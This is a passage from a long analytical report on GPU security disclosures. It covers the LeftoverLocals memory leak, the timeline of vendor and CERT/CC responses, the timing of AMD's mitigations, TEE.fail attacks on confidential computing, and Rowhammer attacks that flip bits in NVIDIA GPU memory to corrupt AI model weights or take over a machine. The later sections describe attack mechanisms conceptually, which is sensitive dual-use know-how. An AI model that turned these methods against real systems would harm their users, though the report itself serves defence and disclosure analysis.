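The researchers tested for the flaw with two programs. One, the writer, filled local memory with a known marker value, such as 123, and the other, the listener, copied local memory and searched the copy for that value. Both ran repeatedly, as two different users or in two containers on a server, and as two apps on a phone. If the listener could reliably find the marker, the device was vulnerable. Trail of Bits wrote Vulkan and OpenCL versions of the test, an Android app, and an Apple app that used Metal.

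| GPU designer | Devices tested | What the listener found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Markers |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Markers |
| Qualcomm | Phones with the Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | Markers |
| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Pixel 6, Pixel 7 | Other data, but no markers |
| Imagination | Motorola phone with a PowerVR GE8320 | Only zeros |
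| Intel | NUC mini-PC | Only zeros |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros |

Trail of Bits gave the total as 11 devices from seven vendors but named 14 devices. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings. The firm tested the RX 7900 XT with both Mesa's driver and AMD's own and found the leak with each, so a single faulty driver doesn't explain it.

Finding the marker proves that a device leaks, but finding only zeros is weaker evidence because it covers just one device with one version of its software. The Imagination GPU in the Motorola phone returned only zeros, and Trail of Bits would have had only that result to publish if Google had not told it on 14 January, two days before publication, that the leak had been seen on other Imagination GPUs. Imagination Technologies lists every release of its driver development kit up to and including 23.2 as vulnerable. It had put a fix into the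 next release in December, so it evidently knew of the problem before Trail of Bits did.

The Arm devices returned data that was neither zeros nor the marker, which could have meant that another program's data was leaking. Arm studied the test program and its output and concluded that the listener was reading memory that its own process had used earlier. Trail of Bits accepted this explanation. The absence of markers supports it, since a leak between the two programs should have exposed some of them. But the test could not trace the data to its origin, so the finding that Arm's GPUs were safe rests mainly on Arm's own analysis.

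The sample also left out most of the hardware used for AI in data centres. The NVIDIA device was a gaming card, and the Intel device was a small desktop computer. None of the AMD devices was an Instinct accelerator, though AMD's bulletin now covers several Instinct models.

### From report to publication

Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. CERT/CC acknowledged it on 11 September, began contacting vendors and arranging a CVE number, and set a provisional publication date of 11 December. That allowed 91 days, about twice CERT/CC's usual 45 and close to the 90 days that Sorensen later called the usual deadline.

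AMD acknowledged the report on 14 September and Qualcomm on 15 September. On 29 September NVIDIA replied that the flaw did not affect its products. Academic researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs years before, and Trail of Bits suggested that their work might have led NVIDIA to deal with the problem.

On 22 September, two weeks after the first report, Khronos, the consortium behind OpenCL and Vulkan, received Trail of Bits' findings. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined the discussions over time. On 4 December, Keshri (2023) recorded the AMD flaw in Red Hat's bug tracker under the title *CVE-2023-4969 hw*. Red Hat makes a Linux distribution, so at least one distributor had six weeks' warning.

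Vendors had asked for more time, and on 22 November Trail of Bits postponed publication by 36 days, to 16 January 2024. During the delay, Qualcomm released its first firmware fix and Google prepared mitigations for ChromeOS. AMD planned its first mitigations for March, so waiting for AMD would have kept the flaw secret for at least another six weeks, even though attackers could already study the fixes that Imagination and Qualcomm had released.

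Qualcomm sent the firmware containing its fix to the public linux-firmware mailing list on 11 January, five days before the embargo ended. The risk was probably small, because compiled firmware is much harder to interpret than a source-code patch. Sorensen said in a 2024 talk at the BSides SF security conference that the disclosure had gone "smoothly all things considered".

Trail of Bits said it gave vendors 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes, but it published 130 days after its report to CERT/CC and did not explain the difference. The firm probably counted from the day the vendors received the report, since 125 days before publication on 16 January was 13 September, two days after CERT/CC began contacting vendors and one day before AMD's acknowledgement. If it had counted from its report to CERT/CC on 8 September, the 125 days would have ended on 11 January, the day it learned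 of Qualcomm's fix, but the embargo continued after that. Under either count, companies that joined later had less than 125 days.

The firm's original report also contained two conflicting accounts of its dealings with Apple. In one place the firm wrote that, despite repeated attempts to contact Apple through CERT/CC, it had heard back only on 13 January. In another it wrote that Apple "did not respond or engage with us regarding the disclosure". The second statement was probably left over from a draft that predated Apple's reply. In a version dated 1 February, Trail of Bits corrected it to say that Apple had not responded or engaged until three days before the embargo ended, which matches the 13 January date.

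When Trail of Bits repeated its tests on 10 January, before Apple had answered, the iPad Air no longer leaked but the MacBook Air still did. Apple then confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes. It had begun selling phones with the A17 in September 2023, the same month it received the report, so it may have already known about the problem. Apple did not say when it had found the flaw or which older devices it had fixed. If Apple had answered in September, Trail of Bits could have told owners of older iPhones and Macs much more about whether they were at risk.

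Several of the most important answers came in the final week, between 11 and 14 January, when Trail of Bits heard about Qualcomm's firmware, Google's ChromeOS releases, Apple's new processors and Imagination's vulnerable GPUs. The approaching deadline may have prompted some of these replies, although some of the work behind them must have started earlier. Their timing left the firm little time to check them. For example, Google's information about Imagination arrived too late for Trail of Bits to obtain and test the relevant devices before publication.

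On 16 January Trail of Bits released its test programs and demonstration code with its report. This gave attackers a starting point while many devices had no fix. But the reading program was so short that a written description of the flaw would have helped them almost as much, and the test programs gave owners one of the few ways to check whether a device was vulnerable. SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’* reported that week that there was no complete list of affected GPUs from all the vendors.

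### Where the vendors stood on 16 January

The next table combines the firm's timeline with the vendors' statements to CERT/CC, which published its note VU#446598, *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, on the same day. Microsoft and Google were not among the seven GPU designers, but they appear because they joined the case as software makers.

| Company | First reply | Position on publication day |
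|---|---|---|
| AMD | 14 September | Vulnerable, with mitigations planned from March |
| Qualcomm | 15 September | Vulnerable, with firmware fixes for some devices |
| NVIDIA | 29 September | Not affected |
| Apple | 13 January | A17 and M3 fixed, with no full account of older devices |
| Arm | Date not published | Not affected |
| Imagination | Date not published | Fixed in driver kit 23.3 |
| Intel | None to Trail of Bits | No statement |
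| Microsoft | Date not published | "By design", case closed |
| Google | Date not published | Mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS |

AMD was among the first to reply but the furthest from a fix. Trail of Bits wrote that AMD was still investigating possible mitigations. But AMD first published its own bulletin the same day, and SecurityWeek reported from it that AMD planned to release mitigations in March 2024 and leave them off by default. The first mitigations didn't arrive until May.

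AMD rated the flaw medium severity. In the Trail of Bits test, the attacker ran their own program, which anyone with permission to use the GPU on a shared machine could also do. AMD's bulletin attributes the danger to a "compromised GPU kernel", so an administrator might think that an attacker must first break into someone's program, and might underestimate the risk.

Qualcomm's firmware patch fixed only some of its GPUs. SC Media reported that the patch covered the Adreno 630 family, in devices with the Snapdragon 845 chip. Both phones where Trail of Bits had found the leak used other Snapdragon chips. Qualcomm said more updates were coming. Someone who read only that Qualcomm had issued a patch could have wrongly assumed that it covered their phone.

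Intel's position is the hardest to establish. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note lists Intel as not affected but includes no statement from the company. Trail of Bits had received no reply from Intel and had only its own test results. It later wrote that it had tested two Intel GPUs, though its list of devices shows one. CERT/CC may have relied on that testing, or Intel may have told it something privately. The record gives no reason for the listing, so it is weak evidence that untested Intel GPUs are unaffected.

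Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "to be by design" and closed the case without giving reasons. CERT/CC's record allows only two answers, affected and not affected, and lists Microsoft as not affected. Yet Trail of Bits had seen the leak on a Windows 11 computer with an AMD graphics card. Microsoft may have meant that the GPU driver should clear local memory, so its own software needed no change. That would be a defensible view of who should write the fix, but the entry could still mislead Windows users into thinking their computers were safe.

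The record has other gaps. CERT/CC names Qualcomm as vulnerable in the text of the note but leaves it out of the list of companies, so an automated tool that read only the list would miss it. The list marks Imagination as affected, but the note's opening description doesn't mention it. The list also marks Red Hat and the Android Open Source Project as affected, without a statement from either, and gives Google no status.

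One entry marked as not affected is for "Vivante Health". Vivante is also the name of a GPU designer, so CERT/CC may have chosen the wrong company from a directory, but the entry has no statement that would confirm this or rule it out. If it did, the GPU designer may not have received the early warning it should have had.

These gaps matter because CERT/CC's note was the one public page meant to cover every vendor. CERT/CC describes the machine-readable version as a limited advisory that mainly identifies companies rather than products, and refers readers to the vendors for details. The record links to bulletins from only two vendors, AMD and Imagination. A data centre with several makes of GPU would have had to find the rest of the information itself.

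### What CERT/CC and Khronos could and could not do

CERT/CC spared Trail of Bits seven separate negotiations by contacting the vendors, continuing to try to reach Apple and collecting the answers in one place. Without the shared CVE number, a customer might not have connected AMD's bulletin with Imagination's entry, because AMD called the problem "GPU memory leaks" and Imagination called it a "local memory data leak".

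Including software companies in the disclosure also protected some users sooner and made the published findings more accurate. Google prepared mitigations for Chromebooks with AMD GPUs when AMD had none ready for its own customers. It also gave the researchers evidence of the vulnerability in Imagination GPUs, which their own tests had not found.

CERT/CC could not force vendors to reply or finish their fixes on time. Apple took 124 days from the start of CERT/CC's outreach to reply, Intel never replied to Trail of Bits, and AMD still had no mitigation by the extended date. CERT/CC and Trail of Bits could only publish anyway. CERT/CC advised GPU users to keep their devices up to date and read what their vendors said, but AMD had no update to offer when the flaw was published. Trail of Bits suggested changing every GPU kernel to overwrite its local memory before finishing, but admitted that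 this would be difficult for many users. Most GPU code is in libraries that its users did not write, and a compiler may remove the overwriting step because it appears to serve no purpose.

Khronos helped mainly by putting Trail of Bits in touch with people at several of the affected vendors. It also discussed how specifications and tests might change. Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, sponsored by Google, and disclosed this in the report. A researcher without that connection might have found it harder to get the same help.

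On publication day, Khronos's president, Neil Trevett, welcomed the research and said the consortium was exploring "additional actions" on its specifications, conformance tests and cooperation between vendors. A conformance test checks whether a product follows a specification, so adding a test for leftover data could expose the same mistake in future GPUs before they reach customers. Trevett's statement did not commit Khronos to a particular test or date.

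Better testing would probably have helped more than a new rule, because Vulkan's existing rule on isolating memory had not stopped AMD and Qualcomm GPUs from leaking through Vulkan. All three Apple devices had leaked through Apple's Metal interface, over which Khronos had no comparable influence, so only Apple could add such tests there.

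## Judging what each vendor shipped

When Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, Apple had fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm had patched some of its GPUs, Imagination had sent new driver code to its licensees, and AMD was planning mitigations. A customer comparing these responses has to ask the same questions about each product separately, because a vendor may fix one product a year before another with the same flaw.

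### Five questions and two measures

Five questions cover most of what a customer needs to know:

- Does the response cover this product? A vendor may announce a fix for one family of chips when the customer owns another.
- Is the protection on by default? Many owners never change a driver setting, so an optional protection may not reach them.
- Does it close every route? An attacker may be able to get similar data through another programming interface, from another kind of memory or from a neighbouring virtual machine.
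- What does it cost? Owners may have to accept slower work, lose a feature or buy a new device.
- When did it arrive?

A response has to pass the first three tests to count as a fix rather than a partial fix.

Two measures help in judging timing. Let R be the date of the report, P the date of publication, and F the date the vendor released a fix for a particular product.

- Days from report to fix = F − R
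- Days exposed after publication = F − P, or zero if the fix came first

A customer needs to know both the days from report to fix and the days exposed after publication, when attackers could read about the flaw but owners had no fix to install. A slow vendor can still have zero days of exposure if the researcher agrees to a long enough embargo.

For LeftoverLocals, R is 8 September 2023, when Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC. P is 16 January 2024. CERT/CC began contacting vendors three days after it received the report, so figures counted from R slightly overstate how long the vendors had known.

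Both measures cover only the vendor's release and leave out the patch gap, the delay before a fix reaches users' devices. When a protection is optional, they apply only to owners who turn it on, and all other owners are still exposed.

### How long the LeftoverLocals fixes took

The table applies both measures to the LeftoverLocals responses with known or promised dates. Where a vendor gave only a month, the range runs from the first day of that month to the last. AMD's dates come from its bulletin on the flaw, SB-6010.

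| Product | Response available | Days from report to fix | Days exposed after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination driver kit 23.3 | December 2023 | 84 to 114 | 0 |
| Qualcomm firmware for some GPUs | 11 January 2024 | 125 | 0 |
| Chromebooks with AMD or Qualcomm GPUs | 16 January 2024 | 130 | 0 |
| AMD Instinct MI300X, between virtual machines | May 2024 | 236 to 266 | 106 to 136 |
| AMD Radeon RX 5000, 6000 and 7000 on Linux | 21 May 2025 | 621 | 491 |
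| AMD Radeon RX 7000 on Windows | 5 June 2025 | 636 | 506 |
| AMD Instinct MI210, between virtual machines | 9 June 2025 | 640 | 510 |
| AMD Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 on Windows | Planned for October 2025, release unconfirmed | 754 to 784 if on time | 624 to 654 if on time |

The zeros for Imagination and Qualcomm make their responses look better than they were for many users, because device makers still had to deliver both fixes and Qualcomm's fix covered only some of its GPUs.

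Google put its mitigations into the current release of ChromeOS and a long-term version for organisations that update less often. Chromebooks with AMD GPUs therefore had some protection at least 106 days before AMD released its first mitigation. This suggests that the hardware alone did not cause AMD's delay. But Google had to support only one operating system on a limited range of computers, while AMD had to support Windows, Linux and virtual machines on many generations of GPU. Trail of Bits didn't explain how Google's mitigations worked, so it is unclear whether they blocked every route of attack or slowed the computers.

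Apple is missing from the table because it gave no release dates. Its statement to CERT/CC mentions only the M3 and A17 processors, but Apple seems to have repaired the iPad Air too. That tablet, which had the much older A12 processor, no longer leaked in January 2024. Apple could not have changed the circuits of a tablet already sold, so it had probably fixed the leak with a software update. If so, software could fix the leak on at least one older chip, and owners of the M2 MacBook Air, which still leaked, had reason to ask for an update too.

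CERT/CC last revised its note on 17 January 2024, the day after publication, so the note would not show any later patches from Apple or Qualcomm. Owners of older Apple and Qualcomm devices can check for a fix by looking for CVE-2023-4969 in the vendors' update notes or by running the published test.

### How AMD's isolation mode works

Mesa's driver had leaked local memory because an attacker's kernel could run before the separate kernel that cleared it. Trail of Bits concluded that the computation and the clearing must be atomic, meaning no other kernel can run between them. The firm's test can catch this flaw because its two programs run at the same time and compete for the GPU.

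AMD responded to LeftoverLocals with a new operating mode. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how it works on Linux. The driver makes processes take turns on the GPU. Between turns, it runs a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that erases local memory and the registers, which hold the values the GPU's cores are working on. AMD's mode also clears memory with a separate program, but the driver doesn't let another process start until that program has finished.

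AMD's bulletin mentions only that the protective mode clears registers, although LeftoverLocals leaks data from local memory. According to the Linux documentation, the mode clears both registers and local memory. Windows users have only AMD's general assurance that the mode addresses the flaw. They could check by running the Trail of Bits test with the mode off and then on. If the marker values appear only when the mode is off, the protection works against that test on that machine.

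The mode is off until an administrator enables it. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several processes at once, and to slow them more as the number of processes grows. Clearing the registers has a smaller effect on performance. AMD gives no figures for either slowdown, so a data centre would have to measure the effect on its own work before deciding whether to enable the mode.

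The Linux version lets administrators limit the slowdown. On a GPU that supports partitions, they can protect some partitions and leave others at full speed. They can also leave the mode off and run the cleaner by hand, for example each time a user logs out. That protects the previous user's data from the next user, but it doesn't separate programs running at the same time. In May 2025 AMD's developers added an option to keep the turn-taking without the cleaner, so an auditor should check that both parts are on.

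Instructions for the mode were slow to appear. AMD's bulletin refers readers to release notes and product documentation. *drm/amdgpu* (2024), a patch that documents the mode in the Linux driver, is dated 7 November 2024, six months after AMD began releasing mitigations.

### AMD's changing dates

AMD first planned to start releasing mitigations in March 2024 but began in May. The current text of its bulletin, SB-6010, gives only the May date. The revision history entry for 30 July 2024 records that AMD changed the rollout month but doesn't give the original one. Anyone judging a vendor's punctuality therefore needs dated copies of its bulletins as well as the latest version.

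AMD revised SB-6010 eleven times between its first publication and 18 July 2025. In August 2024 it removed one group of Ryzen 3000 processors from the list of affected products and added two groups of newer processors. On 7 November 2024 it changed the planned driver versions from numbers beginning with 24, for 2024, to numbers beginning with 25, for 2025. It added the Ryzen AI 300 series to the affected products in January 2025, a year after publication. An owner who checked the bulletin only in early 2024 could therefore have been wrong about whether their processor was affected.

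Data-centre customers did not always get their fixes first. Keshri noted in Red Hat's bug tracker on 22 May 2024 that AMD was aiming to release a host driver in July, but did not say for which product. AMD released the host driver and firmware for the MI210 on 9 June 2025, four days after the Windows driver for RX 7000 gaming cards. The MI210 fix addressed leaks between virtual machines, which may belong to different customers, so it would have made sense to release it well before the gaming driver. For several other data-centre products, including the MI25 and the Radeon PRO V620, AMD lists no version and tells customers to contact its engineers.

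Owners of AMD's newer cards also have to change a setting to turn on the optional mode. The RX 9000 series launched in March 2025, more than a year after the flaw became public, but the bulletin lists it alongside the RX 7000. Apple, by contrast, had put fixes into its new processors.

The bulletins do not show whether the Windows drivers for the RX 5000 and 6000 series arrived. SB-6010 still lists October 2025 as the target. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* (SB-6013), which has more recent information, covers a related leak involving the same mode and drivers. AMD revised it on 28 October 2025 and again on 23 February 2026. It moved the target for the older Vega cards to December 2025 but left the RX 5000 and 6000 series at October, with no release date or complete version number.

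AMD may have released the drivers on time without updating the table, or it may have missed the date without setting a new one. If the drivers were still missing on 23 February 2026, owners had been exposed for 769 days after publication. AMD's plans for these cards were also unclear. heise online's *Confusion over AMD's graphics drivers for RDNA 1 and 2* reported that AMD decided in late October 2025 to put these two generations into maintenance mode, a reduced level of driver support. heise expected AMD to keep supporting them in some form because new handheld consoles use the same graphics design, but that doesn't show that AMD shipped this mitigation.

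The February 2026 revision raises a similar doubt about some laptops and handhelds. In SB-6010, AMD had directed owners of Ryzen 7040 and 8040 processors to the RX 7000 entry, which listed Windows driver 25.6.1. SB-6013 now lists version 26.1.1 for these processors. AMD does not explain whether the earlier driver failed to protect them. The safest course is to install the later version and check that the mode is on.

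### Leaks from registers and global memory

SB-6013 and a third bulletin show that LeftoverLocals was one of several similar flaws. "Whispering Pixels", a paper by Frederik Dermot Pustelnik, Xhani Marvin Saß and Jean-Pierre Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin, describes how a malicious GPU program could read pixel data that another program had left in registers. AMD published SB-6013 in August 2024, gave the leak its own number, CVE-2024-21969, and rated it medium severity.

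The isolation mode clears registers as well as local memory, so an administrator who had already enabled it for LeftoverLocals would have been protected against the other leak too. Owners whose products had no driver supporting the mode were left waiting for protection against both leaks.

The third leak was in global memory, which holds a model's weights. AMD described it in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* (SB-6019), published in February 2025. AMD's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear this memory, so a malicious process on the same GPU could read data another process had left there. The attacker needed only ordinary user rights. AMD scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10, rating the possible loss of confidentiality as high but finding no way to alter data or interrupt work.

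Erasing local memory and registers does not clear global memory, so this leak needed a separate fix. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, released in July 2024, included the fix seven months before AMD's bulletin. Users of AMD's separately packaged Radeon driver waited until 21 May 2025, 85 days after publication, and some embedded processors had no listed fix until 31 July, 156 days after. AMD mentions no setting that owners must change, so the fix appears to work by default. AMD lists its main Instinct accelerators as unaffected and does not believe that products using ROCm, its software for GPU computing, have the flaw.

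Reese Levine reported the global-memory leak with Tyler Sorensen and Adelin Travers, both of whom AMD credits for LeftoverLocals. In January 2026, AMD also credited Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss for reporting the leak. AMD's bulletin gives no date for either report, so the number of days from report to fix is unknown.

In just over a year, AMD published separate bulletins about leftover data in local memory, registers and global memory. After LeftoverLocals, a customer could reasonably have asked AMD which other GPU memories could hold old data and what cleared each one. If a vendor addresses only the memory named in a report, outsiders may be the ones to find the next leak.

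### The case for an optional and gradual fix

AMD has some good arguments for leaving the mode off by default. Someone exploiting LeftoverLocals must already be able to run a program on the victim's machine. On a home computer with one user, a malicious program can often read that person's files without using the GPU. Turning the mode on everywhere would slow down the computers of many people who would gain little from it. The Linux version applies to graphics as well as computing, so programs that draw on the screen would also have to take turns.

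These arguments are much weaker for a server with several customers. Anyone with an account can run GPU programs there, and keeping customers' data apart is part of the service the operator sells. The NVIDIA and Intel devices in the Trail of Bits test returned zeros without any special setting, so protection by default is possible on some GPUs. It may reduce performance more on AMD's GPUs, because AMD's mode stops processes from running in parallel. AMD could still have enabled the mode by default on data-centre products that customers share and left it off on gaming cards. Data-centre operators who trusted all their users could then have disabled it.

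The number of GPU designs explains some of the delay. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reported that AMD's Linux work began with its Instinct accelerators, with other GPUs to follow. Phoronix later described a patch that added the cleaner for one integrated graphics design. If each design needed its own cleaner and testing, a release covering all of AMD's products at once would have taken a long time.

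This work gives AMD a fair reason to release mitigations in stages, but it does not explain why the MI210 fix arrived after a gaming driver, or why AMD left an expired target date in its bulletin. Phoronix could not tell from the published patches whether the cleaner for integrated graphics was a response to a security flaw or a customer request, and owners reading that patch had no obvious reason to treat it as urgent.

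### TEE.fail and attacks outside a vendor's scope

A vendor may also accept that an attack works and decline to fix it, as Intel and AMD did with TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that became public on 28 October 2025. In confidential computing, the processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts the program's memory so that even the server's operator should not be able to read it. Before sending data, a customer can ask for an attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and the protection is on.

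*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with equipment costing less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Because the encryption was deterministic, the same data in the same place always produced the same encrypted result, and the repeated patterns revealed information about secret keys. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date protection, which let them forge attestations. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server.

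The attack also affected GPUs, without the researchers breaking into one. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, they explained that NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU. Because they controlled the CPU's attestation, they could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. A customer would then see proof of a protected GPU while the work ran without protection.

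The researchers told Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD and Intel both published responses on the day the attack was publicly disclosed. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting virtual machines. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change an earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. Cybersecurity Help reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement.

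Neither timing measure can be calculated when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, so a customer's records should show the refusal and the vendor's reason. Otherwise the customer can easily lose track of the flaw. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, notes that Intel stated its position without a CVE number. A scanner that searches by CVE number would therefore have nothing to report. Intel's *Product Security Bulletins*, a list that runs to April 2026, shows no update to the TEE.fail notice after the day it was published.

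Citing an AMD paper from 2020, Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that even before the attack, hardware makers did not claim complete protection against people with physical access. A repair would be difficult because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in current processors through microcode, the updatable code inside a processor. The weaker encryption helped Intel raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

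But many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain services that let anyone join with their own server if it produces a valid attestation, so the operator may be the attacker and already has the machine. The vendors' refusal is reasonable for customers who rent from a cloud provider with secure buildings and trusted staff, but it leaves a service that accepts strangers' servers without most of the protection it was relying on.

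AMD sometimes mitigates flaws that fall outside its threat model. In AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to mitigate another physical attack. But the flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also required physical access and fell outside the same threat model, and AMD still released mitigations for several EPYC server processors on 2 December 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on EPYC security, describes AMD's approach to attacks on memory as selective. The difference may be that AMD could address the firmware flaw with an update, while TEE.fail depends on how the hardware encrypts memory.

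The same paper gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction between physical and software attacks. Its researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an EPYC processor, which derives its attestation key from that secret. Their method differed from TEE.fail's, but it meant that the processor's attestation key could be stolen without physical access to the server.

In response to TEE.fail, some services accept a server's attestation only if they can confirm that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users approve individual processors known to be in secure places, and only those processors can receive their secrets.

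## When there is no patch: Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

A driver could erase the data exposed by LeftoverLocals, although AMD took up to 21 months after the report to release some of its mitigations. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses rows of memory until cells in adjacent rows lose their charge, and a driver cannot strengthen those cells. Between July 2025 and August 2026, university researchers published five Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA mainly advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC was enough to protect against four of the attacks, but GPUThor gave an ordinary user full control of a computer with ECC on.

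### How Rowhammer flips bits and how ECC responds

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read or write data, the memory chip has to activate the whole row that contains it. Each activation makes cells in neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program activates a row often enough, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses the damaged row, so the usual checks on which memory it may use don't stop it.

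Cells also lose charge on their own, so the chip regularly refreshes every row by restoring its charge. GDDR6, the type of graphics memory in the cards that researchers attacked, refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, and an attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) needed at least 12,300 to 15,800 activations on the four NVIDIA cards they measured. Fitting that many into 32 milliseconds requires roughly one activation every two to three microseconds.

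Memory makers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, about 16 in the GDDR6 chips that researchers studied. Attackers get around it by activating many decoy rows, which displace the dangerous ones from the tracker.

ECC works after a bit has flipped. NVIDIA does not publish its ECC method, but Lin and colleagues concluded from their tests that an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The outcome depends on how many bits flip within a 16-byte block.

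- One flip: the check bits show which bit is wrong. The GPU corrects it, adds one to an error counter and carries on.
- Two flips: the check bits show that the data is wrong but not where. The GPU reports an uncorrectable error, stops every program running on it and needs a reset.
- Three flips: the check bits can look exactly as they would after a single flip somewhere else. The GPU then "corrects" a healthy bit, which leaves four wrong bits and no warning. This is a silent error.

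### GPUHammer and the advice to turn on ECC

Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Separate graphics cards looked like harder targets because their memory responds more slowly and refreshes more often, which leaves less time for an attack. On 15 January 2025, three researchers at the University of Toronto told NVIDIA that they had flipped bits on one of these cards, an A6000. They also told the large cloud providers.

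*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight bit flips in four memory banks of an A6000 GPU. A bank is a group of rows that share the circuit used to read them. The A6000 has 384 banks, so the test covered about 1 percent of the card's memory. At that rate, the whole card would have several hundred bits that could be flipped.

Flipping a single bit in an AI model's weights was enough to ruin its accuracy. The weights were 16-bit numbers, and the researchers targeted the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets a number's size. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. Accuracy fell below 1 percent in all five image-recognition models they tested, in one case from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU, and the attacker had arranged for the victim's data to be stored where a bit was vulnerable to flipping.

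NVIDIA confirmed the problem and published a security notice in July 2025, between 167 and 197 days after the report. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes the notice, in which NVIDIA wrote that the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That was accurate for GPUHammer, which had produced only single-bit flips. But the researchers wrote on their website that ECC left the hardware flaw in place and that later attacks might flip several bits at once, as attacks on ordinary memory had already done.

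ECC also reduces usable memory and slows the GPU. On an A6000, the check bits take up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes, so a model that barely fit before may no longer fit. In the Toronto tests, AI models ran up to 10 percent slower. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites earlier measurements of a 3 to 10 percent slowdown and a loss of up to 12 percent in memory bandwidth.

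Because of these costs, ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards, so owners who never saw NVIDIA's notice stayed unprotected. People who rent GPUs may not be able to follow the advice. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider that Lin and colleagues used for their GPUThor tests did not let customers turn ECC on.

AMD published its bulletin, SB-7049, on 3 December 2025, at least four months after NVIDIA's notice. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) credits the Toronto researchers with reporting the issue but doesn't give a date. The researchers' account of their disclosure names NVIDIA and several cloud providers but not AMD, so it is unknown how long AMD took to respond to the report.

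The bulletin lists 12 families of Radeon products as supporting GDDR6 and says AMD supports ECC for that memory. It does not specify which of the listed cards have ECC, how to turn it on or how much it slows them down. It also has no CVE number or severity score. AMD says ECC will either fix a corrupted value or report it. That is true for one or two bit flips in a block, but three can cause silent errors, which the bulletin does not mention.

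### From flipped bits to control of the computer

GPUHammer let an attacker corrupt another user's data but not read it or choose what to write. Three attacks published in spring 2026 went much further by flipping bits in page tables. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, so it determines which memory the program can access. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

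If a flip changes a page table entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker's program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. Each entry also records whether an address lies in GPU memory or in the computer's main memory, so the attacker can try to reach main memory too. Whether that works depends on the IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can use.

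Hu and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and all of main memory, which is enough for an attacker to take over the machine. Once they knew where the card's weak bits were, the attack averaged 63 seconds over 100 trials.

*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, independently reached the same goal by corrupting the page directory, the table that points to the page tables. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 gaming card and 202 on an A6000. The team used these flips to open a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

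Accounts differ on whether GDDRHammer needed the IOMMU to be off. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about both attacks, lists this condition only for GeForge, which could suggest that GDDRHammer works with the IOMMU on. The GDDRHammer paper does not mention the setting. Lin and colleagues write that both attacks ran with the IOMMU off, and Schneier on Security reports the same.

The results suggest that the IOMMU was not restricting the GPU in Hu and colleagues' tests. They could read all of main memory, whereas a working IOMMU would have confined the GPU to the areas its driver had opened to it. They used Ubuntu, a version of Linux on which the IOMMU is often off by default.

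GPUBreach, made public on 3 April 2026, gave an attacker a root shell with the IOMMU on. Its researchers, also at Toronto, found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of them in useful positions. Finding each useful flip took about three hours, but taking control of GPU memory then took less than 20 seconds. They used that control in several ways:

- They copied secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library while another program was using them, and succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts.
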